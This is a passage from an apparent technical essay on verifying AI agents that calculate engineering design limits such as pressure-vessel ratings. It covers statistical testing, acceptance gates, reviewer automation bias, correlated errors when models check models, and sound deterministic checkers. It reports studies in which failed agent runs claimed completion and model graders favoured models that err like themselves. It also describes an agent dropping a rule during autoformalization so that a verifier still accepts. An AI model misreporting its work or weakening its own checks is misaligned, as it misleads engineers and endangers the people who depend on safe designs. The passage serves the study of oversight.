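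If a company keeps trying new versions until one passes, that version may have passed by luck. With ten versions that each have an error rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a perfect score on 299 vessels. Correcting the agent after a failure and repeating the old tests is no better, because the correction may work only for those vessels. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can also introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures afterwards gives confidence in the repair. A corrected agent therefore needs to be tested on new vessels.

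### What an average error rate can hide

The bound applies only to vessels like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody could yet use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. So a supplier's tests on other customers' vessels would not be enough for a company whose fabricators use different forms.

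A low average can also hide a type of vessel that the agent always gets wrong. Suppose one vessel in 200 has a repaired weld, and the agent misreads every repair record. Its error rate is 0.5%, which is below the 1% maximum, and it has the same 22% chance of passing the test as before, but it gives every repaired vessel a wrong limit. To rule this out at the same confidence, the company would need 299 repaired vessels in the test, and another 299 for every other group it wanted to assess separately.

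Errors also accumulate over a long calculation. If an agent completes each of twenty independent steps correctly 99% of the time, it gets all twenty right with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. To reach 95% for the whole calculation, it would need an error rate of about 0.26% per step. Testing each step separately to show this would take nearly 1,200 correct results for every step, whereas 59 correct results for the whole calculation would support the same 95% success rate.

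The steps of a real calculation are rarely independent, because one confusing document can cause several errors. With twenty steps that are each 99% reliable, the chance of at least one error can be between 1% and 20%, depending on how much the errors overlap. Testing complete calculations removes the need to estimate this overlap, although testing steps separately is more useful for finding out what went wrong.

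### Accepting some results and passing on the rest

A company can decide separately for each of an agent's results whether to use it, accepting the result when there are good signs that it is right and otherwise having an engineer do the calculation. Tan describes a statistical gate for this. Software combines signals such as test results, consistency checks and agreement between models into a score. The gate admits the result if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains and passes the task to a fallback chosen in advance.

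Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 limits right. The gate admits 800 of its results, four of which are wrong. The error rate among the admitted results is 0.5%, compared with 5% for the agent overall. Engineers handle the remaining 200 vessels, where the agent made its other 46 errors.

Tan sets two targets for such a gate. The error target, α, is the largest acceptable share of wrong results among those the gate admits. The coverage target, c, is the smallest share of all results that it must admit. Without a coverage target, a gate that rejected everything would meet any error target. The company has to calibrate the gate so that

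P(error rate among admitted results ≤ α, and coverage ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the sample of past cases that the company uses for calibration. If the company fixes the threshold beforehand and finds no errors among the admitted results, it can apply the zero-failure bound to those results. With 80% coverage, it would need about 374 vessels to get 299 admitted results. The coverage would need its own confidence bound. If the company chose the threshold from the same data, the calculation would change.

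The gate works only if the score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and an agent's own account of its work does this poorly. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows. Of the failed runs with one agent program, Claude Code, 75.5% ended with a message that the work was complete. Expressions of doubt are also hard to interpret. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the questions they got wrong and OpenAI's on only 7%, so a threshold based on one model's hedging could be useless for another.

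Tan's guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- The agent stays fixed, so a model update means calibrating the gate again.
- The company can define a recurring population of tasks, and the calibration sample represents it.
- A trusted procedure supplies the right answer for every case in the sample.
- The company watches for changes in the population, such as a new fabricator with different forms.

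A plant operator with thousands of similar vessels and good records could meet these conditions. The guarantee would still apply only to the admitted results as a group, so it would not show that the limit for any particular vessel was right.

### One-off designs

The statistical gate doesn't work for a one-off design, because there is no population to sample. The magnet assembly that Roberts and colleagues designed had eight shells. Even if an agent had calculated all eight limits correctly, and engineers treated the shells as a random sample of similar ones, the zero-failure bound would allow an error rate of up to 31%.

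A company may not be able to enlarge the population by treating its new vessel as one of all the pressure vessels it has designed, because the features that make the vessel new may be the ones the agent gets wrong. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same problem for software and note that there is no convincing measure of how similar two products are. They also show that a short record of success proves little. For someone who starts with no opinion about a method's success rate, the expected chance that the next project will succeed after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful projects, this is 11/12, or about 92%, and it applies only if the next project resembles the others.

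Tan excludes one-off work from the statistical gate and does not accept a subjective probability in place of the missing sample. One-off work includes much of the most demanding engineering, such as a new aircraft structure or the first reactor of its type. For this work, a company would have to check the particular result or leave the calculation to an engineer and established software.

### Very low failure rates

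Testing takes impractically long for the most critical systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years.

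Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different statistical method. Someone with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To give it the same chance of running a billion hours, they would first have to watch it run for a billion. Evidence about how developers built the program helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

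Both papers are mainly about software that runs continuously, such as a flight controller that processes ten inputs a second. A design office might need only a few hundred pressure limits a year. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish a very low failure rate for a system that receives inputs rarely, if they can test it much faster than it normally runs. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their estimate of a million years of testing falls to 16 days.

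Testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli say often takes longer than running the program. By 2011, faster computers had made very long tests feasible. In a follow-up that year, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the remaining doubts were more about whether testers could trust the test equipment and the source of the right answers.

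The main difficulty in testing the vessel agent is that an engineer would have to read the weld records of every vessel in the test. A computer could run the agent on 30,000 vessels, but at ten minutes per vessel, an engineer would need about 50 hours to check 299 vessels, 500 hours for 2,995, and 5,000 hours for 29,956, or roughly three years of one person's work. The engineers would also need to be very accurate. If their readings were wrong for one vessel in 500, the test could not support a claimed error rate of 0.1%.

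Measuring software reliability may still be useful despite the findings of these papers. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied setting the fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that other writers had attributed to them, and said that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

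### How later checks change the target

An agent that calculates design limits doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight controller if somebody else is likely to catch its mistakes. Suppose a company wants no more than one wrong limit in 10,000 to reach a finished vessel. If a later check catches 99% of wrong limits, the agent can get 1% of its limits wrong, because 1% of 1% is one in 10,000.

| Wrong limits that the check catches | Acceptable error rate for the agent | Error-free tests of the agent |
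|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 |

The company also has to test how reliably the reviewers catch errors. It could plant wrong weld factors in a sample of calculations, as suggested earlier for automotive reviews. If the reviewers find all 29 of 29 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such errors. If they find all 299 of 299, it can be 95% confident that they catch at least 99%. The company could thus replace 29,956 tests of the agent with 299 tests of the agent and 299 planted errors for the reviewers. Each claim would have 95% confidence, so the company could be at least 90% confident that both were true.

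This is a good argument for accepting a weaker bound, but the multiplication is valid only if the check catches the agent's real mistakes as reliably as planted ones. If the agent errs mainly on records that also confuse reviewers, the check will catch fewer errors than the test suggests. Similarly, a relief valve adds protection only if its setting comes from a separate calculation.

Measured catch rates could support a company's rating for error detection under ISO 26262, but under DO-178C they could only help the company argue for a lower qualification level.

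At the published error rates, almost all of the protection would come from the check. The best pair of models in the finite-element study got about 7% of programs wrong, so a check would have to catch about 99.86% of errors to meet the target of one in 10,000. An agent that only calculates limits for one type of vessel may be much more accurate, but the company would have to show this with its own records.

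## Checking by engineers and by other models

Tools whose results are independently verified are exempt from qualification, and EASA extends this exemption to AI tools. The exemption relies on the check catching wrong answers. That is doubtful for some common checks, because people often miss errors in automated work and language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

### The agent as an authoring assistant

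The best argument for relying on checks is that engineering companies would have to change very little. They already have a second person check calculations, because a junior engineer, for example, can misread a weld record. Criterion III requires such a check for safety-related designs at US nuclear plants. If an agent writes the draft, the same check applies and a named engineer is still accountable for the result. The company doesn't need to know how the model works or how often it is wrong.

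Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, similarly argues that models can draft compliance documents, including safety arguments and summaries of test results, as long as companies "constrain them to verifiable sources". Parasoft has a commercial interest, but the condition is sensible because a reviewer can check a statement much faster if it comes with a source.

US licensing law already assigns this kind of accountability. A licensed engineer can normally seal only documents that they prepared or that others prepared under their responsible charge, which means their direct control and personal supervision. The engineer can delegate a calculation but still has to answer for it, and can face discipline for sealing work they did not supervise. Many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, although the manufacturer may still name a responsible engineer. If an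 agent does the calculation, responsible charge would presumably mean deciding which records and edition of the code apply, and understanding the result well enough to defend it.

This duty gives the engineer a strong reason to check carefully, but it doesn't make the error easier to see. If an engineer seals a limit of 2.46 MPa in good faith, the engineer is accountable for the vessel's limit, but the limit is still wrong. As Tan points out, a record that someone accepted a result does not show that the result is correct.

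Tan also separates two arrangements that "authoring assistant" can cover. In the first, the AI advises and an authorized person produces the deliverable, while in the second, the AI produces it and an authorized person decides whether to accept it. An agent that delivers a finished report for signature belongs to the second. The engineer who signs that report can accept the value it gives for the joint efficiency E, which they would have had to find themselves if they had written the calculation.

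### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. Tan cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. It causes errors of omission and commission. In the vessel example, an engineer who does not open the weld record because the agent reported no problem makes an error of omission. An engineer who gets 2.09 MPa by hand, sees 2.46 MPa in the report and changes the hand calculation to match makes an error of commission.

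A clear explanation can make this worse. Tan also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. For example, the agent might report that the shell is seamless and that E is therefore 1.0. An engineer who knows the code will agree with the reasoning and may not notice that the shell is welded.

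Both studies predate today's agents, and neither shows how often an engineer would miss a wrong weld factor. NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman noted in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (May 2025) that supervising a model is a different task from doing the work, and that we don't know how well people supervise models. They called for experiments. Until more have been done, a company would get its best evidence by planting errors and testing whether its own reviewers catch them.

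Even a good result in such a test may not last. If an agent gets one limit in 100 wrong, a reviewer who checks five reports a day will see an error about every four weeks. If the agent improves to one in 1,000, the reviewer will see one about every 40 weeks and may well become less careful.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe and can run to more than 500 pages. Reviewers who struggle to find the argument may comment mainly on the presentation. A language model's draft will usually be well presented, so such a review would find little wrong with it.

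Engineers can also be too suspicious of language-model tools, and Thomas and Wagner list unwarranted rejection as a risk alongside over-reliance. Rejecting a correct limit wastes time, which is less dangerous than putting a wrong limit into the vessel's controller.

### Reading a calculation and redoing it

Whether an engineer catches the wrong E depends on where the check starts.

| What the engineer does | What the engineer finds | Does this catch the wrong E? |
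|---|---|---|
| Reads the report for plausibility | An ordinary pressure for a steel vessel, and correct arithmetic | Probably not |
| Recalculates from the agent's list of inputs | 2.46 MPa again | No |
| Compares each input with the document the agent cites | Whatever that document says about the weld | Only if the agent cited a document that shows the weld |
| Works out the limit from the weld records before opening the report | E = 0.85 and a limit of 2.09 MPa | Yes, if the records are right |

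The last check works because the engineer has to supply a value for E, and so has to find out how the fabricator made the shell. The company should have the engineer record that value before seeing the agent's, because someone who has already read that the shell is seamless may look for evidence that confirms it.

Comparing inputs with their sources is quicker, and it may be enough if the company specifies the source in advance. For example, the company could require the agent to take E only from the fabrication record, and could reject any report that cites another source for it.

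No desk check will help if nobody recorded a repair to the weld, because only an inspection of the vessel could reveal it.

### How much time a full check leaves to save

Suppose an engineer needs 30 minutes to find the records, calculate the limit and write the report, and a second engineer needs 10 minutes to redo the calculation from the records. If an agent replaces the first engineer, engineers' time per vessel falls from 40 minutes to 10, plus the time to correct wrong reports.

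However, two people used to read the weld record, and now only one does. If each engineer misreads one record in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one vessel in 10,000. If the agent misreads one in 20, the agent and the remaining engineer will both be wrong about one in 2,000. The company could add a second human reader and still finish in half the original time. The saving would be smaller for the finite-element analysis of the vessel's cover, because a full independent check means building a second model, which could take as long as building the first.

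The US Department of Energy tried this division of labour on a much larger document. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an AI tool from the company Everstar drafted a chapter of a licence application for a generic gas-cooled reactor. It produced 208 pages in about a day, which the department estimates would normally take a team four to six weeks. Experts had written the safety documents the tool worked from and detailed instructions for each step, which required the tool to cite its sources. An expert reviewer found the chapter consistent with a "Revision 0 document", or first draft.

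The article doesn't say how long the review took, so the total saving is unknown. One expert would need 52 hours at 15 minutes a page, or 208 hours at an hour a page. Even the longer review, at more than five working weeks, would be less work than several people would do in four to six weeks.

The tool sometimes confused safety limits with operating ranges. An agent could make the same mistake with the vessel by reporting its normal working pressure as its maximum. Both figures would be in the vessel's documents, so a reviewer who checked only that the number appeared in the cited source would accept the wrong one. A department spokesperson said the tool also found gaps and inconsistencies in the source documents that several human reviews might have missed. The department now plans a separate tool to record and resolve them.

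Graydon and Lehman are more sceptical about savings. They examined 14 works on using language models to write or criticize assurance arguments, the reasoning in a safety case. Eight described some test of the models' performance. Several of the tests were quizzes about notation, with answers available in online manuals. Others asked a model to reproduce parts of small examples from academic papers, which could have been in its training data. In one test, a model fully identified more than half of the known objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider.

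Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that these abilities extended to full safety arguments. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a newer model would also need a better test. They also argue that automating the typing may do little to reduce cost, because thinking is the hard part of an assurance argument. This applies less to the pressure report, where finding the records and writing up the result take much of the time.

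They also suggest comparing the models with cheaper alternatives, such as giving people checklists. For the vessel, a checklist with fields for the weld type and its source record might prevent the error at almost no cost.

### A second model as the checker

A second model could check the limit in seconds. But if both models misread the weld record in the same way, they will agree on 2.46 MPa and nobody will look further. The chance that both are wrong is

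P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. Across pairs drawn from 15 open models, the correlation between errors in the models' answers was about 0.25.

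Suppose two models each misread 5% of weld records. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 0.25% of the vessels, and the second model would expose 95% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, both would be wrong about 1.4%, and the second model would expose only 71%. These figures assume that when both models are wrong, they give the same value of E, since two different values would still reveal a problem.

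More accurate models would not solve this unless their errors also became less correlated. If both models have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the second repeats a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the first's errors, which is close to ρ when p is small. At a correlation of 0.25, the second model would miss about a quarter of the first's errors. To let through no more than one wrong limit in 10,000, the agent would then need an error rate of about 0.04%, which takes roughly 7,500 error-free tests to show. If reviewers catch 99% of errors, 299 error-free tests are enough.

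Models' errors may become more correlated as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs.

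In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. When they grouped the models by accuracy and compared those from different developers, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models grade other models' answers, and the graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Both studies used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not hold for current agents that read weld records.

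Using a second model from a different company only slightly reduces shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found less correlation between models from different families, but these models accepted the same false claims almost as often as models from the same family. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates.

### Independently written programs

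Software engineers faced the same problem before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it with each other, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

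The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

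*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same circle. As with the weld factor, the agents had applied a rule to a case it doesn't fit.

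Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method. However, one program caused more than half of all the failures, and leaving it out would have reduced the average to about 173 without any voting. Voting protects well against one unusually poor program, but much less against a mistake that most of the programs share.

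Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain they would have got if the programs had failed independently.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and an answer counted as right if it matched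 the majority view of 100 people.

Ambiguity is less of a concern in mathematics. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including several of the leading ones in mid-2026. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, so no vote among their answers could have been right on those 17.

### What a second model is good for

A model can still be a useful reviewer, particularly for spotting physically impossible values. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, gave Claude an example design in which a vehicle had to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres. The model correctly answered that this would take about 3.9 times the acceleration of gravity, more than tyres can provide on any road. But the design record did not give the source of the 10-metre figure, so neither the model nor an engineer could use the record to work out the correct one.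 A limit of 2.46 MPa is physically possible, so a model reviewing the design in this way would probably not flag it. Yu and colleagues found that four older models gave useful comments on safety cases, but some comments were generic or invented, and human reviewers had to sort through them.

A company can also look for contradictions, for example by asking each model separately whether the shell is welded and whether it is seamless. If a model answers yes to both, the company knows, without opening the weld record, that at least one answer is wrong. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, contradictions of this kind exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. This check misses the error if both models consistently describe a welded shell as seamless.

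Giving the second model different documents, such as the fabrication record instead of the data sheet, would remove one shared source of error. The company could then have a second engineer check every vessel on which the models disagree. But the first engineer should still work out every limit from the weld records, even when the models agree.

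## Checking by deterministic programs and proofs

A conventional checking program applies the same rule to every vessel, however well the agent words its report, and engineers can inspect the rule. This avoids two problems with other forms of review. An engineer who has read that a shell is seamless may not look for a weld, and a second model may misread a data sheet in the same way as the first. But the program can check only what someone has been able to write as a rule.

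### What a sound checker guarantees

A checker is sound if it accepts only outputs that meet a stated condition. Tan expresses this as

V(i, o) = accept ⇒ Ŝ(i, o)

where i is the input, o the agent's output, V the checker and Ŝ the formalization (the version of the requirement that a program can check). The arrow means that whenever the checker accepts an output, the output meets the condition.

This guarantee does not depend on the agent's error rate. Whether an agent gets half its answers wrong or one in a million, every accepted output meets the condition, though the company has to handle many more rejections from the less accurate agent. The company doesn't need 299 test vessels to support the guarantee, and it doesn't need to retest the agent when the supplier changes the model. The guarantee also applies to one-off designs, for which a statistical gate is impossible.

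A sound checker also makes repeated attempts less dangerous. Retrying against an imperfect check raises the chance that a wrong answer is accepted, but a sound checker never accepts an output that violates the condition it checks, however many times the agent tries. The agent can still find an output that meets the condition but not the requirement behind it.

A sound checker may reject good outputs. For example, one that accepts pressures only in megapascals would reject a correct limit in pounds per square inch. A checker that rejected every output would also be sound, but it would be useless. When the checker rejects an output, the company needs a fallback, such as having an engineer do the calculation.

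The company also needs evidence that the checker is sound, since a typing error in its formula could make it accept wrong limits. The best evidence is a mathematical proof, and Tan points out that with such a proof it doesn't matter who wrote the checker. Without a proof, the company has to rely on tests and reviews, which are more convincing if the checker's developers worked independently of the agent.

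### Programs that supply evidence for their answers

Some programs produce evidence along with each answer. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call this evidence a witness. A simple checker uses the witness to confirm the answer.

Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. The user can easily confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but can't as easily rule out a larger common divisor. A certifying program also supplies −3 and 7, which satisfy −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must divide the left side of this equation, so it must also divide 21 and can't be larger. The user can check this without knowing how the program found −3 and 7.

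Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper, adopted this approach for their software library LEDA after discovering a bug in one of its programs. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has found a suitable witness. They also want users to understand why the witness proves the answer correct, because a short checker is of little use if nobody can tell what its acceptance means.

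A checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks, so it is easier to prove correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes earlier work that used proof software to prove checkers from LEDA correct.

Proof checkers apply the same idea to logic. A satisfiability solver looks for values that meet a set of logical conditions. If it finds some, anyone can check them by substituting them into the conditions. If it reports that none exist, it can supply a proof for a separate program to check step by step. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated this kind of arrangement for aviation, using a qualified proof checker to check the output of an unqualified analysis program.

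A verifier can also check a generated program for all permitted inputs, whereas tests cover only some. The survey *ESBMC* explains two methods, bounded model checking and k-induction. Bounded model checking follows a program for a limited number of steps and looks for inputs that violate a stated property. K-induction can prove that the property holds for runs of any length.

The pressure calculator from the earlier example has no loops, so bounded checking could cover it completely. Engineers could use the verifier to show that the calculator never returns more than 0.385SE. This check would catch a calculator that ignored its E input and always used 1.0, because with E = 0.70 and the thickest permitted wall it would return about 0.385S, well above the bound of 0.27S. It would miss other errors, such as a formula that gives limits that are too low.

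Companies have less experience qualifying such verifiers. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study of whether qualifying formal methods tools was feasible, because such tools had rarely gone through the process. In 2026, *ESBMC* still lists compliance with safety standards as an open challenge.

### Qualified inspectors for unqualified code generators

Aviation companies already combine an unqualified generator with a qualified checker. With MathWorks software, engineers draw a control system as a model in Simulink, and Embedded Coder turns the model into source code. A separate program, Simulink Code Inspector, then compares the code with the model. According to MathWorks' *Simulink Code Inspector*, the inspector builds its own representation of the model, independently of the code generator, so an error in the generator should show up as a mismatch.

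In *Dissimilar tools*, Pothon explains that the verification exempting a generator from qualification can combine reviews, analyses and automated checks, as long as together they meet every objective that applies to the output. Entry D.7 in DO-330's questions and answers covers using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one.

The checker cannot put an error into the airborne software, so it normally falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the company also uses the checker's result to justify dropping other work, criterion 2 applies, and the checker needs TQL-4 for level A or B software.

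MathWorks' *Simulink Code Inspector and Polyspace Qualified under DO-330* (2015) announced that the inspector and its supporting data had met TQL-4 in an audit with Transport Canada, the Canadian authority. The announcement does not say which criterion applied, but TQL-4 is enough for either use at level A.

A company could use the same arrangement for an agent by qualifying a small checker at TQL-5 or TQL-4 and leaving the agent, which could not reach TQL-1, unqualified. The checker must not write the limit into the controller's data itself, because its output would then become part of the software and criterion 1 would apply. Engineers would also have to review whatever the checker doesn't cover.

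The evidence needed to qualify a checker is manageable, and the vendor can supply much of it. MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* (2017) describes a kit of documents and automated tests. For tools that use mathematical proof, the kit also includes references that support their soundness.

The company may have to restrict its designs to those the checker can handle. MathWorks' *Qualified Code Verification* explains that the inspector supports only some of Simulink's functions, and that a separate program confirms beforehand that a model uses only those. A pressure checker could similarly cover only cylindrical shells with one type of weld, and the company would send all other vessels to an engineer.

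### A checker for the vessel's pressure limit

The simplest checker for the vessel recalculates the pressure from the inputs in the agent's report:

```python
def check_arithmetic(r):
    """r is the agent's report: S, E, t, R and the limit P."""
    P = r["S"] * r["E"] * r["t"] / (r["R"] + 0.6 * r["t"])
    return abs(r["P"] - P) <= 0.01
```

The agent reports a limit of 2.46 MPa with E = 1.0. The checker calculates 2.457 MPa from the reported inputs and accepts the report, although the correct limit is 2.09 MPa. The checker is sound for the condition it tests, but that condition is too weak because it requires only that the limit match the reported inputs.

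A better checker takes the extent of X-ray inspection, or radiography, from the vessel's weld inspection record. Suppose an engineer has approved a table that gives E for each extent, for the one type of weld the company uses:

```python
E_TABLE = {"full": 1.00, "spot": 0.85, "none": 0.70}

def check_weld(r, records):
    """records holds the weld inspection record of each vessel."""
    extent = records[r["vessel"]]["radiography"]
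    return check_arithmetic(r) and r["E"] == E_TABLE[extent]
```

The record for the example vessel lists "spot", so the checker rejects E = 1.0. It accepts a new report with E = 0.85 and 2.09 MPa. If a vessel has no record, the program stops with an error, which the surrounding software must treat as a rejection.

Several errors can still get through:

- **Other inputs.** The checker takes S, t and R from the agent. If the agent used the allowable stress of a stronger steel, 150 MPa instead of 138, the checker would accept a limit of 2.27 MPa.
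- **The vessel's identity.** If the agent gives the wrong vessel number, the checker looks up the wrong record.
- **The record.** A repair that nobody recorded, or a mistake in typing up the inspection, leads to the wrong E.
- **The table.** Its values may be too high for another type of weld.
- **The formula.** The checker doesn't know whether the shell is a cylinder or a cone, or whether the cover is weaker than the shell.

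The company could add rules for the other inputs fairly easily. The questions about the record and the formula are harder, because the answers may not be in any file the program can read.

### The gap between the requirement and its formalization

A checker can give the wrong verdict on a requirement if the formalization doesn't capture the requirement or if the checker doesn't implement the formalization correctly. Engineers can sometimes rule out the second problem with a proof, but Tan argues that they generally can't prove that a formalization captures a requirement written in ordinary language.

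The formalization can be wrong because the regulation is ambiguous or someone copied a threshold incorrectly. It can also leave out something every engineer takes for granted, such as the load at which a criterion applies. Reviewers can trace each clause of the requirement to a rule, test the rules on known cases, and have a second person derive the rules independently. These steps make errors and omissions less likely but can't show that none remain.

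Experience in aviation suggests that this gap deserves the most attention. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to the requirements themselves, such as those for the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control system, which did not address the danger of a single faulty sensor.

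Tan derives a formula for whether a sound checker and an agent do better than engineers working alone. The change in the share of correct results is

P(E) × (q − γ)

where P(E) is the share of the agent's results that the checker accepts (E here stands for acceptance, not joint efficiency). Of these accepted results, q is the share that engineers working alone would have got wrong, and γ is the share that meet the formalization but not the requirement.

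Suppose an agent gives wrong limits for 50 of 1,000 vessels, always with correct arithmetic, and engineers would get 10 wrong. The arithmetic checker accepts all 1,000, so γ is 5% and the company has 40 more wrong limits than before. If the weld rule catches 48 of the 50, engineers calculate those 48 limits themselves. Two of the other 952 limits are wrong, whereas engineers would have got nine or ten of them wrong. The agent therefore makes the company's results worse with the arithmetic checker and better with the weld rule, although both checkers are sound.

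The comparison assumes that engineers do as well on the rejected vessels as they would have without the agent. The company also has to measure engineers' errors on the vessels the checker accepts, which may be easier than the rest. The formula does not apply to one-off designs.

An agent should not be free to change the formalization. In autoformalization, a language model translates a requirement into formal conditions and revises them until a verification tool accepts the result. If the model drops the weld rule during these revisions, the tool may still accept the remaining conditions. An engineer therefore has to approve the final conditions as well as the first draft, and any later change needs a new version and a new approval.

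### A separate arrangement for each piece of work

Tan's framework divides a project into units of work. For each unit, it records how AI takes part, what decides whether the AI's output is accepted, what happens if it isn't, and what evidence supports the arrangement. A unit has to be uniform enough for one arrangement to suit all of it. For example, a report's numbers and its clarity could be separate units, because a program can check only the numbers.

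If established software already does the work and AI would add nothing useful, the company keeps the software. Otherwise, if AI can't contribute or isn't permitted, people do the work without it. If AI may only advise, a person produces the result. If AI may produce the result, the company uses a sound checker if one already exists, a statistical gate if it has calibrated one, and otherwise an authorized person.

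The table applies this to the vessel, whose cover needs a finite-element analysis.

| Unit of work | AI role | What decides acceptance | Fallback | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the inputs and their sources | Drafts the list | An engineer compares it with the records | The engineer writes the list | The engineer's authority and recorded reasons |
| Write the program that defines the cover's geometry | Writes it | A checker measures the geometry | Two more attempts, then an engineer writes it | Tests of the checker, including faulty geometries |
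| Calculate the limit | None | A verified calculator produces it | Stop and investigate | The calculator's verification and permitted input ranges |
| Decide how the bolts hold the cover | Advises | An engineer decides | A specialist decides | The reasons and documents behind the decision |

The evidence can be a proof, measured data, a recorded authorization or engineering evidence such as tests and reviews. Tan calls a unit ready when all the evidence its arrangement depends on is in place, and AI may not take part before then. Readiness means that the company has a justified way of deciding whether the result is acceptable, not that it will be.

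### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the framework on the wing-spar analysis. A spar is the main beam that carries a wing's loads. Tan analysed a tapered aluminium segment of one, 2.4 m long and fixed at one end, with four holes to save weight and three stiffeners. Tan divided the analysis into 17 units and fixed the criteria and tool versions before the run.

Six units used established software without AI. In four others, AI drafted material, including the acceptance criteria, and Tan decided whether to accept it. In another six, Tan made the judgement with AI advice. Only one unit, the program that defines the spar's geometry, used a deterministic checker to accept AI output.

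Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this program in about 40 seconds, in a new conversation without access to the checker or an existing reference program. The checker ran the program and measured the resulting geometry, without relying on any dimensions the program printed. For example, it compared the positions and sizes of the holes with the specification to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt, so the fallback was not needed.

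The checker therefore never had to reject a real mistake by the model. The best evidence that it is sound, though not proof, comes from 32 test cases that Tan ran beforehand. Fifteen were faulty geometries, and the checker rejected all of them. One had a hole 1 mm out of place. Another also had a misplaced hole, but its program printed the correct overall dimensions, so a checker that read only the program's messages would have accepted it.

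Established software then calculated the stresses with three increasingly fine meshes. The criteria required the stress to be below the metal's yield strength and to change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes.

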